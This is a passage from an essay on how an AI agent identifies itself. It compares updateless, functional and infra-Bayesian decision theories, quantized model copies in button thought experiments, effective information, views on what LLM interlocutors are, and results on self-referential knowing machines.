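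Because the agent plans for the worst case, this means it can't usefully prefer that a program *not* run, and it has to regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy calls this odd consequence the most controversial part of the theory. A later version avoids it by keeping, roughly, only the assignments that treat as few programs as possible as running. In that version, an agent that knows nothing about the program's output concludes that a light that ignores the program is not running it. But if the agent then learns that the output is 0, it concludes that the universe is running the program.

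### Why the agent can't use ordinary probabilities

Suppose the light is always green and the agent is 90% sure that the output is 0. Its belief now consists of one distribution, with weight 0.9 on (0, green) and 0.1 on (1, green), plus all smaller assignments. Suppose an assignment that adds up to 1 gives weight w to the triple (0, {0, 1}, green), in which the program isn't running. If s replaces every result with 1, this weight moves to (1, green) and raises the total there from 0.1 to 0.1 + w, which the agent's belief doesn't allow unless w is zero. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged rules out (1, {0, 1}, green). The program is therefore always running in assignments that add up to 1, although nothing in the universe depends on it. With Knightian uncertainty, Θ also contains the distribution with all its weight on (1, green), so the belief allows s to move the weight there.

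The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. To evaluate an action, it keeps only the assignments in which its program returns that action, and it does not rescale their weights. If it had given the action a probability of 1%, the remaining weights would add up to at most 1% and the expected loss would shrink with them, so the actions it considered least likely would look best. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore gives the agent in a toy quantum model complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, then uses the bridge transform to find which copies of the agent exist and what they have observed.

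### How the agent finds itself

Let G(h) be the agent's source code run on a history h of past actions and observations. If the universe is running G(h), it contains the agent with that history. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares a world in which its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand with one in which the program raises the right. If the two worlds differ physically, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

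The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy thinks there is no fact about how many there are. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as one copy or two. If both machines in the button example run G on the same history, the agent does not need the even odds that the causal agent gave to being in each room. It does not press the button, because pressing means that both machines press.

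The way a machine carries out the computation doesn't matter either. Two chips with different circuits run the same programs if their outputs depend on the programs' results in the same way.

### Equal outputs and rounded weights

The theory starts from source code, but it can treat programs with very different code alike. Suppose the agent considers two programs, A and B, and a light is green if A returns 0 and red if A returns 1. If the agent knows that A and B always return the same result, a green light is compatible only with both returning 0. The theory therefore counts both programs as running, even if nothing in the machine corresponds to B's steps. By the same reasoning, a computer that sorts a list by merge sort also runs insertion sort on that list, provided the agent knows that both methods sort correctly.

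Two programs can both be running even if their outputs differ. If the agent knows that A and B always give opposite answers, the light again settles both outputs, so both are running. An agent that understood MacAskill's two calculators could count each as running the other's program. Whether a program is running depends on whether the physical facts settle its output, given what the agent already knows.

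If the agent does not know how A and B are related, a green light leaves B's output open and B need not be running. Which programs a machine runs thus appears to depend on the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry and suggest that the matter may still be objective, because an agent that has learned that A and B agree is part of the universe, so the universe contains a record of the fact. Another agent that knew this would have to accept that B is running. This reply does not cover a universe in which nobody has yet discovered that the programs agree, and Kosoy and Appel leave a formal treatment to later work.

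For a quantized version, the result depends on how closely the agent expects it to match the original. Suppose the program is the shipped model's answer to a yes/no question, the light shows the quantized machine's answer, and the agent thinks the two match with probability c, whichever answer the shipped model gives. If c is at least one half, the total variation distance is 2c − 1, so the highest probability that the shipped program isn't running is 2(1 − c). We can apply this formula to the agreement rates that Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts imply for a 4-bit version of Clef-flash.

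| Questions | Agreement rate | Highest probability that the shipped program isn't running |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 95% | about 10% |
| Original model doubtful | about 76% | about 48% |
| Original model confident | above 99.9% | below 0.2% |

On this theory, the quantized machine almost certainly runs the shipped program on easy questions, but the agent can be close to undecided on hard ones. So the same machine can count as the agent for one question and perhaps not for another.

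A difference in one answer also affects everything after it. Kosoy and Appel make the agent responsible only for histories that its own program, G, would have produced, which means that G ran at every earlier step and returned every earlier action. They add this condition because an agent can't learn anything if it has to allow for simulations of itself with false memories. Suppose the shipped model would give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the quantized copy writes "New York City". The copy's history then contains an answer the shipped program would not have written, so from that point the agent no longer treats the copy's choices as its own. Switching a machine off overnight doesn't cause this, because only the sequence of actions and observations has to be continuous.

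Because so much depends on an agent's outputs, Kosoy has asked whether an agent is anything more than its behaviour. She suggests that the source code may only tell the agent "where" it is in the universe. But she does not think ordinary behaviour is enough, because the theory also gives the agent a computer for running other programs, and how the agent uses it reflects something like its thoughts. To identify an agent, we would have to check that its code is running and that the results it seems to have got from its computer are real.

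### When the designer already knows where the machine is

If the agent uses its source code only to work out where it is, a designer may be able to give it that information more directly. Kosoy's earlier essay *Identity and quining in UDT* raises this objection to updateless decision theory. (*Quining* is a technique that lets a program reproduce its own code.) A programmer who installs an AI in a robot knows that the AI is in the robot, so she has no obvious reason to let it consider itself to be something else with the same source code.

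The essay makes the objection precise with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a player can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An updateless agent takes only the closed box, because its choice also determines what Omega's simulation of it does.

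In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates what an updateless agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. An updateless player finds its own source code in the simulation, so it treats the problem as the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes only the closed box, and gets $1,000,000. A player that uses causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the closed box is full whenever the simulated updateless agent takes only that box.

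The updateless player can't do better by taking both boxes, because the simulated agent would do the same and the closed box would be empty. But its designer could have built a machine that takes both boxes and earns an extra $1,000, because the simulated agent takes one box whatever the designer builds. An updateless agent that could rewrite itself before the game would also choose to become a different kind of agent. The essay argues that source code is too little information for an agent to identify itself by, and that the agent should also use information about its origin. It doesn't conclude that causal decision theory is right.

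The proposed repair separates the *successor*, the program that plays the game, from its *precursor*, the programmer or earlier version of the AI that produced it. The successor calculates what would happen if its precursor had produced a program with a given policy, and follows the policy with the best outcome. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the precursor's choice has no effect on Omega's simulation, so the successor takes both boxes.

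This simple version can still fail if Omega simulates an agent that reasons by the new rule. The successor may suspect that the program its precursor produces would also reason by that rule. Its supposition about the precursor then becomes evidence about Omega's simulation, and it may take one box again. The essay therefore has the successor imagine that the precursor produced a lookup table of prewritten answers. A table does no reasoning, so supposing that it contains a certain answer gives no evidence about the simulation. Because a real table would be astronomically large, another version searches for the best short program instead. It spends part of a fixed time limit on the search and the rest on running the program it finds.

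| Player | Omega simulates an updateless agent | Omega simulates an agent with the repaired theory |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | one box, $1,000,000 | both boxes, $1,000 |
| Causal | both boxes, $1,001,000 | both boxes, $1,000 |
| Repaired theory | both boxes, $1,001,000 | both boxes, $1,000 |

The repaired theory appears to fail in the last column, where a commenter on the essay argues that the agent should take one box and collect $1,000,000. Kosoy answers that an agent with the repaired theory does in fact take both boxes, so the closed box is empty for every player and no designer could have earned more than $1,000. This answer is convincing if Omega settled on a theory to simulate before the designer chose one. But if the designer's choice also determines what Omega simulates, the designer earns more by choosing a theory that leads the agent to take one box.

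Another commenter objects that a suitable problem can make any algorithm look bad, such as a world with a proton beam that destroys every machine running that algorithm. Kosoy replies that the beam responds to the algorithm, whereas the payoff in the anti-Newcomb problem depends only on what the player decides. She concedes that Omega could also penalise any player who makes the same decision as an agent with the repaired theory. If the theory is deterministic, its own agents would always lose. She proposes letting the agent choose at random, so that every decision is equally likely to match. If Omega also studies copies of the player, the copies would need a shared random password that Omega can't read.

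Another worry is that an agent identified by its origin would stop cooperating with its copies. Kosoy replies in *Identity and quining in UDT* that it makes sense for the precursor to count a copy when the precursor's decision is logically connected to the copy, but not when the copy exists by coincidence. Two agents whose precursors are in the same position would still cooperate, because one precursor's decision determines the other's.

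Under this rule, whether the second machine in the button example counts depends on how it got its numbers, so a quantized copy can count when a machine with identical numbers does not. If an engineer made the quantized version from the shipped files, any policy the developer put in those files would largely have carried over. Both machines would then probably press or refrain together, so the developer would want the system to refrain. But suppose the second machine runs exactly the shipped numbers because an unrelated laboratory happened to arrive at them. If the two developers' decisions are independent, the first developer's choice has no effect on the second machine, and the system should press for a gain of 1.

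The repair has its own problems. Dai points out that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what it actually produced. The successor would then have to reason from suppositions it knew were false. Kosoy suggests evaluating these suppositions with only as much computation as the precursor had, but she considers the question unsettled. The precursor may also be a human programmer, who, according to the essay, could not realistically write a formal model of herself into the AI.

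## Rules for choosing a description, tested on decisions

Each way of defining an agent's boundary leads to a decision about the two buttons, and each decision has a drawback, so the two rooms can test rules for choosing a level of description. In the case that Oesterheld calls One Button Per Agent, both machines exist, and a press is worth 1 in the shipped machine's room and −50 in the quantized machine's. Suppose that whichever option the shipped machine takes, the quantized machine takes the same one with probability q, their agreement rate. For an agent that takes this correlation into account, the expected value is 1 − 50q for pressing and −50(1 − q) for refraining. The two values are equal at q = 0.51, so the agent presses only if the agreement rate is below 0.51.

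| Agreement rate q | Value of pressing | Value of refraining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −49 | 0 | refrain |
| 0.94 | −46 | −3 | refrain |
| 0.76 | −37 | −12 | refrain |
| 0.51 | −24.5 | −24.5 | either |
| 0.50 | −24 | −25 | press |

The two rounding kernels of the four-input unit agree about 94% of the time when all inputs are equally likely. A 4-bit version of Clef-flash agrees with the original model roughly 76% of the time on questions where the original was unsure, and even at that rate refraining is better than pressing by 25. An agent that doesn't regard the copy as itself and counts only causal effects ignores q, the probability that the copy makes the same choice, and presses for a gain of 1. If the copy reasons the same way, it presses too, and the total is −49.

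The calculation depends on the words "whichever option the shipped machine takes". Two machines that each refrain 97% of the time, for unrelated reasons, also agree about 94% of the time, because 0.97² + 0.03² is about 0.94. But a press by one doesn't make a press by the other more likely, so the first should press and collect 1. The decision depends on how much a press by one machine raises the probability of a press by the other, which an average agreement rate doesn't measure. Oesterheld makes the related point that a single number can't express how two outputs depend on each other.

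In One Button Per World, only one of the two machines exists, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that doesn't count the quantized machine as a possible self rules out that machine's world and presses the button, even if it started out 99% sure that world was the real one. Counting correlations doesn't help, because a machine in a world with zero probability has no weight in the sum. If the quantized machine's world is the real one, the machine there has the same inputs and follows the same rule, so it takes itself for the shipped system, rules out the world it is in, and destroys 50.

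### The finest description

An agent could identify with the most detailed description that is true of it, down to its kernels, batch size and gates. It would then never mistake another machine's choice for its own, which is sometimes worth a lot. In the four-input unit with every input on, a machine that adds b and c first presses, and a machine that adds from left to right does not. If the machine that presses is in the shipped machine's room and the one that doesn't is in the other, the total is 1. An agent that treated the two as one algorithm would give up that gain for fear of losing 49.

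The rule does badly when the machines mostly match. At q = 0.94, a causal agent that follows it presses because doing so appears to gain 1, but its expected total is −46. The rule also excludes machines that hardly anyone would call different systems, such as a second A100 with the same files but a different set of working blocks. Under the rule, the agent would even become a different algorithm whenever another user's request arrived and changed the server's batch size. It is also unclear how detailed the description should be, since even transistors can be described in terms of their atoms.

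A defender of the rule can reply that an agent can care what a machine does without identifying with it. An evidential agent that identifies with the finest description still refrains from pressing in One Button Per Agent, because pressing remains evidence that the copy presses. The description does no harm as long as the agent doesn't use it for anything. The reply fails in One Button Per World, where the agent uses the description to decide which worlds fit its observations.

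### The function the decision depends on

Functional decision theory, a version of logical decision theory, ties the description to the choice at hand. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to choose the output that would have the best results. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. For example, calculators of different designs all show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such dependence in their colour, since the second would still be pink if the first were green.

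The theory differs from causal decision theory in which variable the agent imagines changing. V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is the agent's observations. The operation do(·) sets one variable and recalculates only the variables that depend on it in G.

- A causal agent picks the action a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a)).
- A functional agent picks the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of its own decision procedure.

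In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the causal agent's graph has no arrow from the action to the closed box, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. The functional agent's graph has arrows from the decision function to both the action and the prediction, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares) defends functional decision theory with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

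The relevant function can be much smaller than the whole model. To decide about the button, a system mainly has to compare 1 with 50. Rounding may change which city the system names as someone's birthplace without ever affecting that comparison. In that case, the quantized copy computes the relevant function even though it answers 5% of other questions differently. But if the system is nearly undecided, rounding helps determine the output, so the relevant function has to include the rounding.

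The dependence can also exist without a copy. In one of Levinstein and Soares's cases, Death finds people by consulting an appointment book that reliably lists where they will be. The book doesn't run anyone's algorithm, but according to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, its entries still depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns, so the agent should imagine them changing along with its choice. By contrast, if a predictor goes only by eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed functional agent takes both boxes too, since nothing it decides affects the prediction. MacAskill regards this as a defect. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that the theory fails to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the case for taking one box was a main reason for proposing it.

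He also complains of implausible discontinuities, where a tiny change in the world changes what it is rational to do. This could happen with the quantized copy if an engineer rounded its weights one at a time. If the copy either computes the agent's function or doesn't, rounding some single weight, out of billions, would change the value of pressing from −49 to 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares have part of an answer, because their graph for Newcomb's problem includes a separate variable for whether the predictor is accurate. Similarly, the graph here can have an arrow from the decision function to the copy and an error variable that lets the copy deviate with probability 1 − q. Pressing is then worth 1 − 50q, which changes smoothly as the engineer works. A participant in the discussion *I want to review FDT* suggests a similar method for functions that are correlated but not equivalent, in which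 the agent is treated as uncertain whether they are equivalent. Suppose the copy computes the same function on this input with probability e, and otherwise presses or refrains with equal probability. An agreement rate of 0.94 then corresponds to e = 0.88, and the agent refrains whenever e is above 0.02.

Both repairs give sensible decisions once someone has supplied the arrow and the number, but the theory doesn't yet supply them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the task of inferring such dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and Levinstein and Soares concede that a full version needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has. The agent also has to reason about an impossibility, because a deterministic function that returns "refrain" on some input could not have returned "press". Kocurek's *Counterpossibles,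 Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* addresses this problem specifically. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that they don't spell out the impossible supposition and suggests using an ordinary one instead. A blog essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, is harsher, calling the theory so underspecified that it gives no real recommendations.

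Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason about impossibilities all the time. For example, mathematicians work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent that asks "What if I used a different function?", which is at least possible. But the predictor models the function the agent actually has, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently, which again means imagining something impossible.

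I think it is fair to call the theory underspecified for a quantized model, but not for exact copies, where its advice is clear. The theory is therefore weakest in exactly the cases where the level of description makes a difference.

### Correlation without identity

Oesterheld himself proposes that the agent stop searching for itself and pretend to be a non-physical object added to every world model. He calls this object a *logical zombie*, a term he takes from Benja Fallenstein. In One Button Per Agent, the agent refrains because a press by the zombie is accompanied by a press in both rooms. In One Button Per World, with even odds and q = 0.94, pressing is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 47 = −23 and refraining is worth −½ × 3 = −1.5, so the agent refrains again.

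Oesterheld rejects a simpler account of implementation, in which a machine implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. His reason is that merge sort and insertion sort have the same outputs but, in his words, very different "subjective experiences". The objection does not apply to the zombie, because the agent makes no claim about which machines implement which programs.

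Relying on correlations can go badly wrong. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential decision theory, a householder has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true:

- she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter
- she has termites and will not pay

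People who receive the letter and pay never have termites, so paying is strong evidence that the house has none. An evidential agent therefore pays, even though the payment doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

The zombie version avoids this trap because it doesn't update on the letter. If termites have probability t, a policy of paying costs $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × t, so the agent refuses.

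A second kind of misleading correlation comes from a common cause. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes a chip likely to fail within a week and also makes the model running on it more inclined to press. Refraining would be evidence that the chip is sound, but it would not repair a faulty one. Defenders of evidential decision theory often answer that an agent that has noticed its own inclination already has any evidence about the fault that its choice would give. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this defence can work in common-cause cases, though not against the termite letter. Oesterheld doesn't think such cases refute evidential decision theory.

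He calls the proposal, in a way, a very wrong answer to the original question, because it maps the agent's algorithm onto fictions instead of real machines. He also finds it counterintuitive that the agent ignores evidence about its own existence. The proposal doesn't help a causal agent, because a zombie has no physical effects, so every option would look equally good. He wonders whether it would be more reasonable to keep ordinary evidential decision theory and count as oneself anything that could potentially be oneself. Under that rule, the agent would refrain in both button problems but could press if the bad world clearly contained no copy. The rule would still need an account of what could potentially be oneself.

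A commenter on *Naturalized induction* asks what the zombie adds to updateless decision theory, which already avoids the search for copies. Oesterheld answers that updateless decision theory leaves its suppositions to an unspecified mathematical intuition, and that his version should be easier to state formally. It still needs the correlations, and *Logical Correlation* reports that there is no established way to estimate them. The essay also quotes *Embedded Agency*'s suggestion that an agent's control over approximate copies should drop sharply as the correlation weakens. In One Button Per Agent the decline is gradual, since the copy's weight in the decision is proportional to 2q − 1, which is 1 for an exact copy, 0.88 at q = 0.94 and 0.52 at q = 0.76.

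### Weighting bridge hypotheses by simplicity

An agent could also refuse to choose a single description and spread its belief over all of them. Solomonoff's theory gives shorter descriptions of the environment more weight, and the same can be done for the links between the environment and the agent. A physical hypothesis h together with a bridge hypothesis b would get a weight proportional to

2^(−(length of h + length of b))

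with lengths in bits, provided that the two together fit the agent's data. This keeps the agent from finding itself in a pebble. It also removes the sudden jumps, since a slightly more complicated link only gets slightly less weight.

In the button problem, pressing is worthwhile for a causal agent only if the odds are better than 50 to 1 that it is not in the quantized machine's room. Under this rule, the odds are that high if the bridge hypothesis for the quantized machine is at least 6 bits longer than the one for the shipped machine. A difference of 6 bits gives odds of 64 to 1 and makes pressing worth about +0.2, while a difference of 5 bits gives odds of 32 to 1 and makes pressing worth about −0.5.

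Six bits is less than one typed character, and the length of a hypothesis depends on the language in which the agent writes it. If the language has a built-in instruction for rounding to 4 bits, the two hypotheses may be about equally long. Otherwise, the agent has to spell out the rounding, which could easily take hundreds of bits. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters little in the long run, because it changes lengths by a limited amount that enough data will outweigh. But if both machines have received the same inputs and given the same outputs so far, the data don't favour either room, and the choice of language determines whether the agent presses.

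The result also depends on what the bridge connects. If it links only the agent's inputs and outputs to places in a machine's memory, the rounding of the weights doesn't matter. The two hypotheses then differ mainly in which room they point to, the odds are close to even, and the agent refrains. If the bridge must also link the agent's weights to the numbers in the machine, the quantized machine needs an extra rule for rounding. Someone therefore still has to choose a level of description before the agent can measure simplicity.

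A defender could point out that the rule doesn't need exact lengths when the stakes are lopsided. An agent that averages over several reasonable languages will refrain as long as the average probability for the quantized machine's room is above about 2%. This policy is sensible for this problem, but it gives no answer when the stakes are more evenly balanced.

Another weakness of weighting possible locations is that other agents can manufacture them. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people using a naturalized inductor to predict messages from a human in a box. An alien civilisation could run many simulations of the same scene, or build real planets as "zoos" that resemble Earth, and choose what the human says in each. The aliens would then have picked the message on most of the Earths that fit the inductor's data. Telling simulations apart from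 real machines wouldn't solve the problem, because the zoos are physical. The essay considers giving natural Earths extra weight for their importance. Anyone with a language model's files can easily create the equivalent of a zoo by running a thousand quantized copies in staged surroundings.

### The level with the most effective information

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares levels of description without referring to decisions or languages. He measures how much a system's present state determines its next state, and argues that a coarse description can score higher than a complete one. Calculating this measure, called *effective information*, takes four steps.

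1. Set the system to each of its n states in turn, equally often.
2. For each starting state, find the probabilities of the possible next states. Average these over all the starting states.
3. For each starting state, calculate how far its own probabilities depart from that average. The unit is bits, and the formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log₂(p / average).
4. Take the mean of the n results.

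In Hoel's example, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps to one of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth state always stays where it is. The average over all starting states gives each of the eight a probability of 1/8. A start in any of the first seven states contributes log₂((1/7) / (1/8)) = 0.193 bits, and a start in the eighth contributes log₂(1 / (1/8)) = 3 bits. The mean is

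(7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

(Hoel prints 0.55). If the first seven states are grouped into one, the system has two states, and it never leaves the one it starts in. Each state contributes log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, so the mean is 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain *causal emergence*. With 1,000 states arranged in the same way, the detailed description scores about 0.01 bits, and the grouped one still scores 1 bit.

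Grouping can raise effective information even without noise. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six AND gates in which many different states lead to the same next state, and grouping raises its effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. The rule is attractive for language models because their rounding errors resemble noise and many of their internal states lead to the same token. Under a rule that discards such detail, a quantized copy might count as the same system.

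On other machines the rule selects the wrong description. In the four-state counter from an earlier example, each state leads to a different next state, so the counter scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With its states grouped into odd and even, it becomes the push-button lamp and scores 1 bit, so the rule favours the four-state description. Suppose the shipped machine's room contains this counter, which presses the valuable button when its state is odd, and the other room contains a simple lamp, which presses the harmful button when it is on. If both start from zero and receive the same inputs, they always act together. A causal agent that identified with the four-state description would not identify with the lamp, so it would press, for a total of −49. Effective information measures how well a description captures a machine's transitions, but the agent needs to know which differences between states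 affect the button.

Another objection concerns the equal weighting in step 1. The eighth state gets one test in eight when the states are separate and one in two after grouping, which accounts for the whole gain. Suppose we instead weight states by how often they occur, and the system is in the eighth state a fraction a of the time and equally often in each of the others. Both descriptions then score −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a). *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found the same exception more generally. The only condition that showed no causal emergence was overall effective information with states weighted by their observed frequencies instead of equally.

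Hoel defends equal weighting by comparing it to a randomised trial, which assigns treatments without regard to how common they are, so the result reflects only what the treatments do. The 2022 paper adds that causal emergence appears under many other measures, and that it appears in individual transitions even with observed frequencies. These replies support causal emergence as a real feature of some systems, but they don't show that an agent should identify with the level where it peaks. Later work makes that identification less natural. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), the measure adds up gains along a path from the most detailed description to the coarsest, so causation is spread over several levels.

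### An interlocutor tied to a conversation

Philosophers have recently asked what a person is talking to when she talks to a language model, which is a similar question from the user's side. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, a hardware instance that serves it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a virtual thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the interlocutor is best understood as a virtual entity bound to a conversation and its memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a mind.

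The hardware is a poor candidate because one server may write the first reply in a conversation and another the second. According to the description of the lecture *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, current models run on distributed cloud infrastructure, not on the single, self-contained machine people once pictured. The abstract model is also a poor candidate, because it takes part in a huge number of unrelated conversations at once. A thread is roughly the sequence of hardware instances that carry one conversation forward.

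*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* sets out Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world store and update the cart, and no single one of them is the cart, yet it is a real object that persists and that a customer can use reliably. According to Keeling and Street (2026), Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from the same engineering, holding that there is no persisting minded entity behind the character the user meets because several models may take part in a single conversation. Keeling and Street argue against him. The shopping cart supports them on persistence, but a cart can persist without having a mind, so the comparison doesn't settle whether there is a minded entity behind the character.

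The interlocutor's location matters to an agent that has to act, because a thread groups machines differently from any of the levels from source code to gates. Congdon finds the search for that location reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. A thread fixes the history but lets the weights, rounding and kernels vary. If the shipped machine handles the first half of a conversation and the quantized machine handles the second, there is one interlocutor throughout, even though the two machines hold different numbers.

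In the two rooms, by contrast, each machine has its own conversation, so there are two threads even if the texts, weights and chips are identical. A causal agent that identified with its thread would not count an exact copy as itself. It would press the button, and the two machines together would lose 49. Chalmers's proposal is about what a user is talking to, and for that purpose it is reasonable to treat two parallel conversations as separate. But an agent deciding whether to press the button has to consider both machines together, because their answers depend on the same computation.

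## What a program can prove about its own code

A decision theory that gives an agent its own source code, as updateless decision theory does, assumes that a program can have its complete text available while it runs. This looks impossible at first, because a program that contained its whole text in quotation marks, plus an instruction to use it, would be longer than itself. The solution is to quote only part of the text and work out the rest from that part. The trick also works in English:

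Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part.

### How a program gets its own text

The logician Stephen Kleene showed that the trick works for any task a program can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* trace the result to a paper of 1938, in which he stated and proved it with little explanation. *The Recursion Theorem* gives it in this form: for every program p there is a program q such that, for every input r,

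q run on r = p run on (q, r)

In other words, q does whatever p would do if someone handed p the text of q. The proof takes three steps.

1. For any text x, let s(x) be the text of a program that, given r, runs x on the pair (x, r). A program can produce s(x) by copying x into a template.
2. Let d be the text of a program that, given a pair (x, r), writes out s(x) and then runs p on the pair (s(x), r).
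3. Let q be s(d). Given r, q runs d on (d, r). The program d then writes out s(d), which is q itself, and runs p on (q, r).

CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, can get its own text for the comparison this way. Other programs could use their text to count their own instructions or simulate themselves on a different input.

However, the text doesn't identify the compiler that translated it or the machine running it. Kleene's theorem covers only the output q gives for each input, and q is the same text on every chip. The theorem also assumes that the machine runs q as written. Suppose a developer ships a model with a stored copy of its weights so that the program can look them up. If an engineer quantizes the working weights but not the stored copy, the program will report the original weights as its own.

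### Machines that list what they know

Having a program's text is also different from knowing what the program does. Logicians study the second kind of knowledge with idealised *knowing machines*. Such a machine lists every sentence of arithmetic that it knows, including sentences about its own knowledge. The sentences are written in the language of Peano Arithmetic with one extra symbol, K, where Kφ means "I know φ" and is true if φ is on the machine's list.

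A machine is *factive* if everything it knows is true, so Kφ → φ holds for every sentence φ. It has *knowledge of factivity* if it also knows each of these statements, so K(Kφ → φ) holds for every φ. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives some simple examples. A machine that lists nothing is factive, since it knows nothing false. A machine that lists every sentence is not, because its list includes "0 ≠ 0". A machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano Arithmetic is factive but lacks knowledge of factivity.

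The machines in the theorems below know basic logic and arithmetic, and whatever follows from what they know. So that their sentences can refer to programs, we number all programs and write W_e for the set of numbers that program e lists. We number sentences too, so W_e can represent a set of sentences.

In the 1980s, William Reinhardt distinguished two ways a machine might know that it is a machine. Let φ(x) be a statement about a number x, such as "program number x never stops".

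- Reinhardt's schema: ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)
- The strong mechanistic thesis: K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Under Reinhardt's schema, there is a particular program e, and the machine knows that e lists exactly the numbers for which the machine knows φ holds. Under the strong mechanistic thesis, the machine knows only that some program does this, not which one.

### Why a machine can't know both its code and its factivity

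Reinhardt showed that his schema conflicts with a machine's knowledge that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. Alexander's shorter proof uses whole sentences instead of statements about a number. It starts from the assumption that a machine knows both that program e lists exactly the sentences the machine knows and that the machine is factive.

1. By a standard construction of Kurt Gödel's, there is a sentence G that Peano Arithmetic proves equivalent to "G is not in W_e".
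2. The machine knows that it knows G if and only if G is in W_e. It therefore knows that KG is equivalent to "not G".
3. If G were false, the machine would know G, by step 2. But whatever the machine knows is true, so G would be true. G is therefore true.
4. Step 3 uses only facts that the machine knows, including its own factivity. The machine can repeat the argument, so it knows G.
5. If it knows G, then G is in W_e, which makes G false. This contradicts step 3.

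Step 4 requires the machine to know that it is factive. If it is factive but doesn't know that it is, G is still true, but the machine can't complete the argument and doesn't know G.

Gödel anticipated this result. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, quotes Gödel's remark to Hao Wang that if a computer equivalent to human mathematical intuition exists, either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly.

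The contradiction is related to the *knower paradox*, which arises from a sentence that amounts to "I don't know this sentence". Koellner explains that epistemic arithmetic, the theory behind these results, treats K as an operator like "not", because treating it as a property of sentence numbers leads to inconsistency under fairly general conditions. A machine that knows its own code faces this risk again, because it knows that K matches "is in W_e", which is a property of sentence numbers. Schwarz takes the paradox as a reason to doubt that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes at all. If he is right, the contradiction may show a fault in the assumptions about knowledge, and not only a limit on machines.

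### Knowing that one has some code

The proof fails under the strong mechanistic thesis because the machine has no particular e from which to build G. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know both this thesis and that whatever it knows is true. Carlson (2000) proved this conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*.

It was difficult to show that a machine with this knowledge would still be factive, because "everything I know is true" also applies to itself. Carlson removes the circularity by giving each piece of knowledge a time. At any time, the machine can know things about what it knew earlier, including that all of it was true. He then shows that the times can eventually be dropped.

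Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, describes how this works using times that are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, and ε₀ is a much larger one. If a statement mentions only knowledge from before ε₀, the machine knows it at time ε₀ if and only if it knows it at time ε₀ · 2. Because later knowledge collapses into earlier knowledge in this way, the times can be erased without harm. Alexander also gives a simpler proof of a weaker result, where the collapse happens at multiples of ω. For this result, he drops the assumption that a machine that knows something also knows that it knows it, and he restricts what the machine knows about its own ability to draw conclusions.

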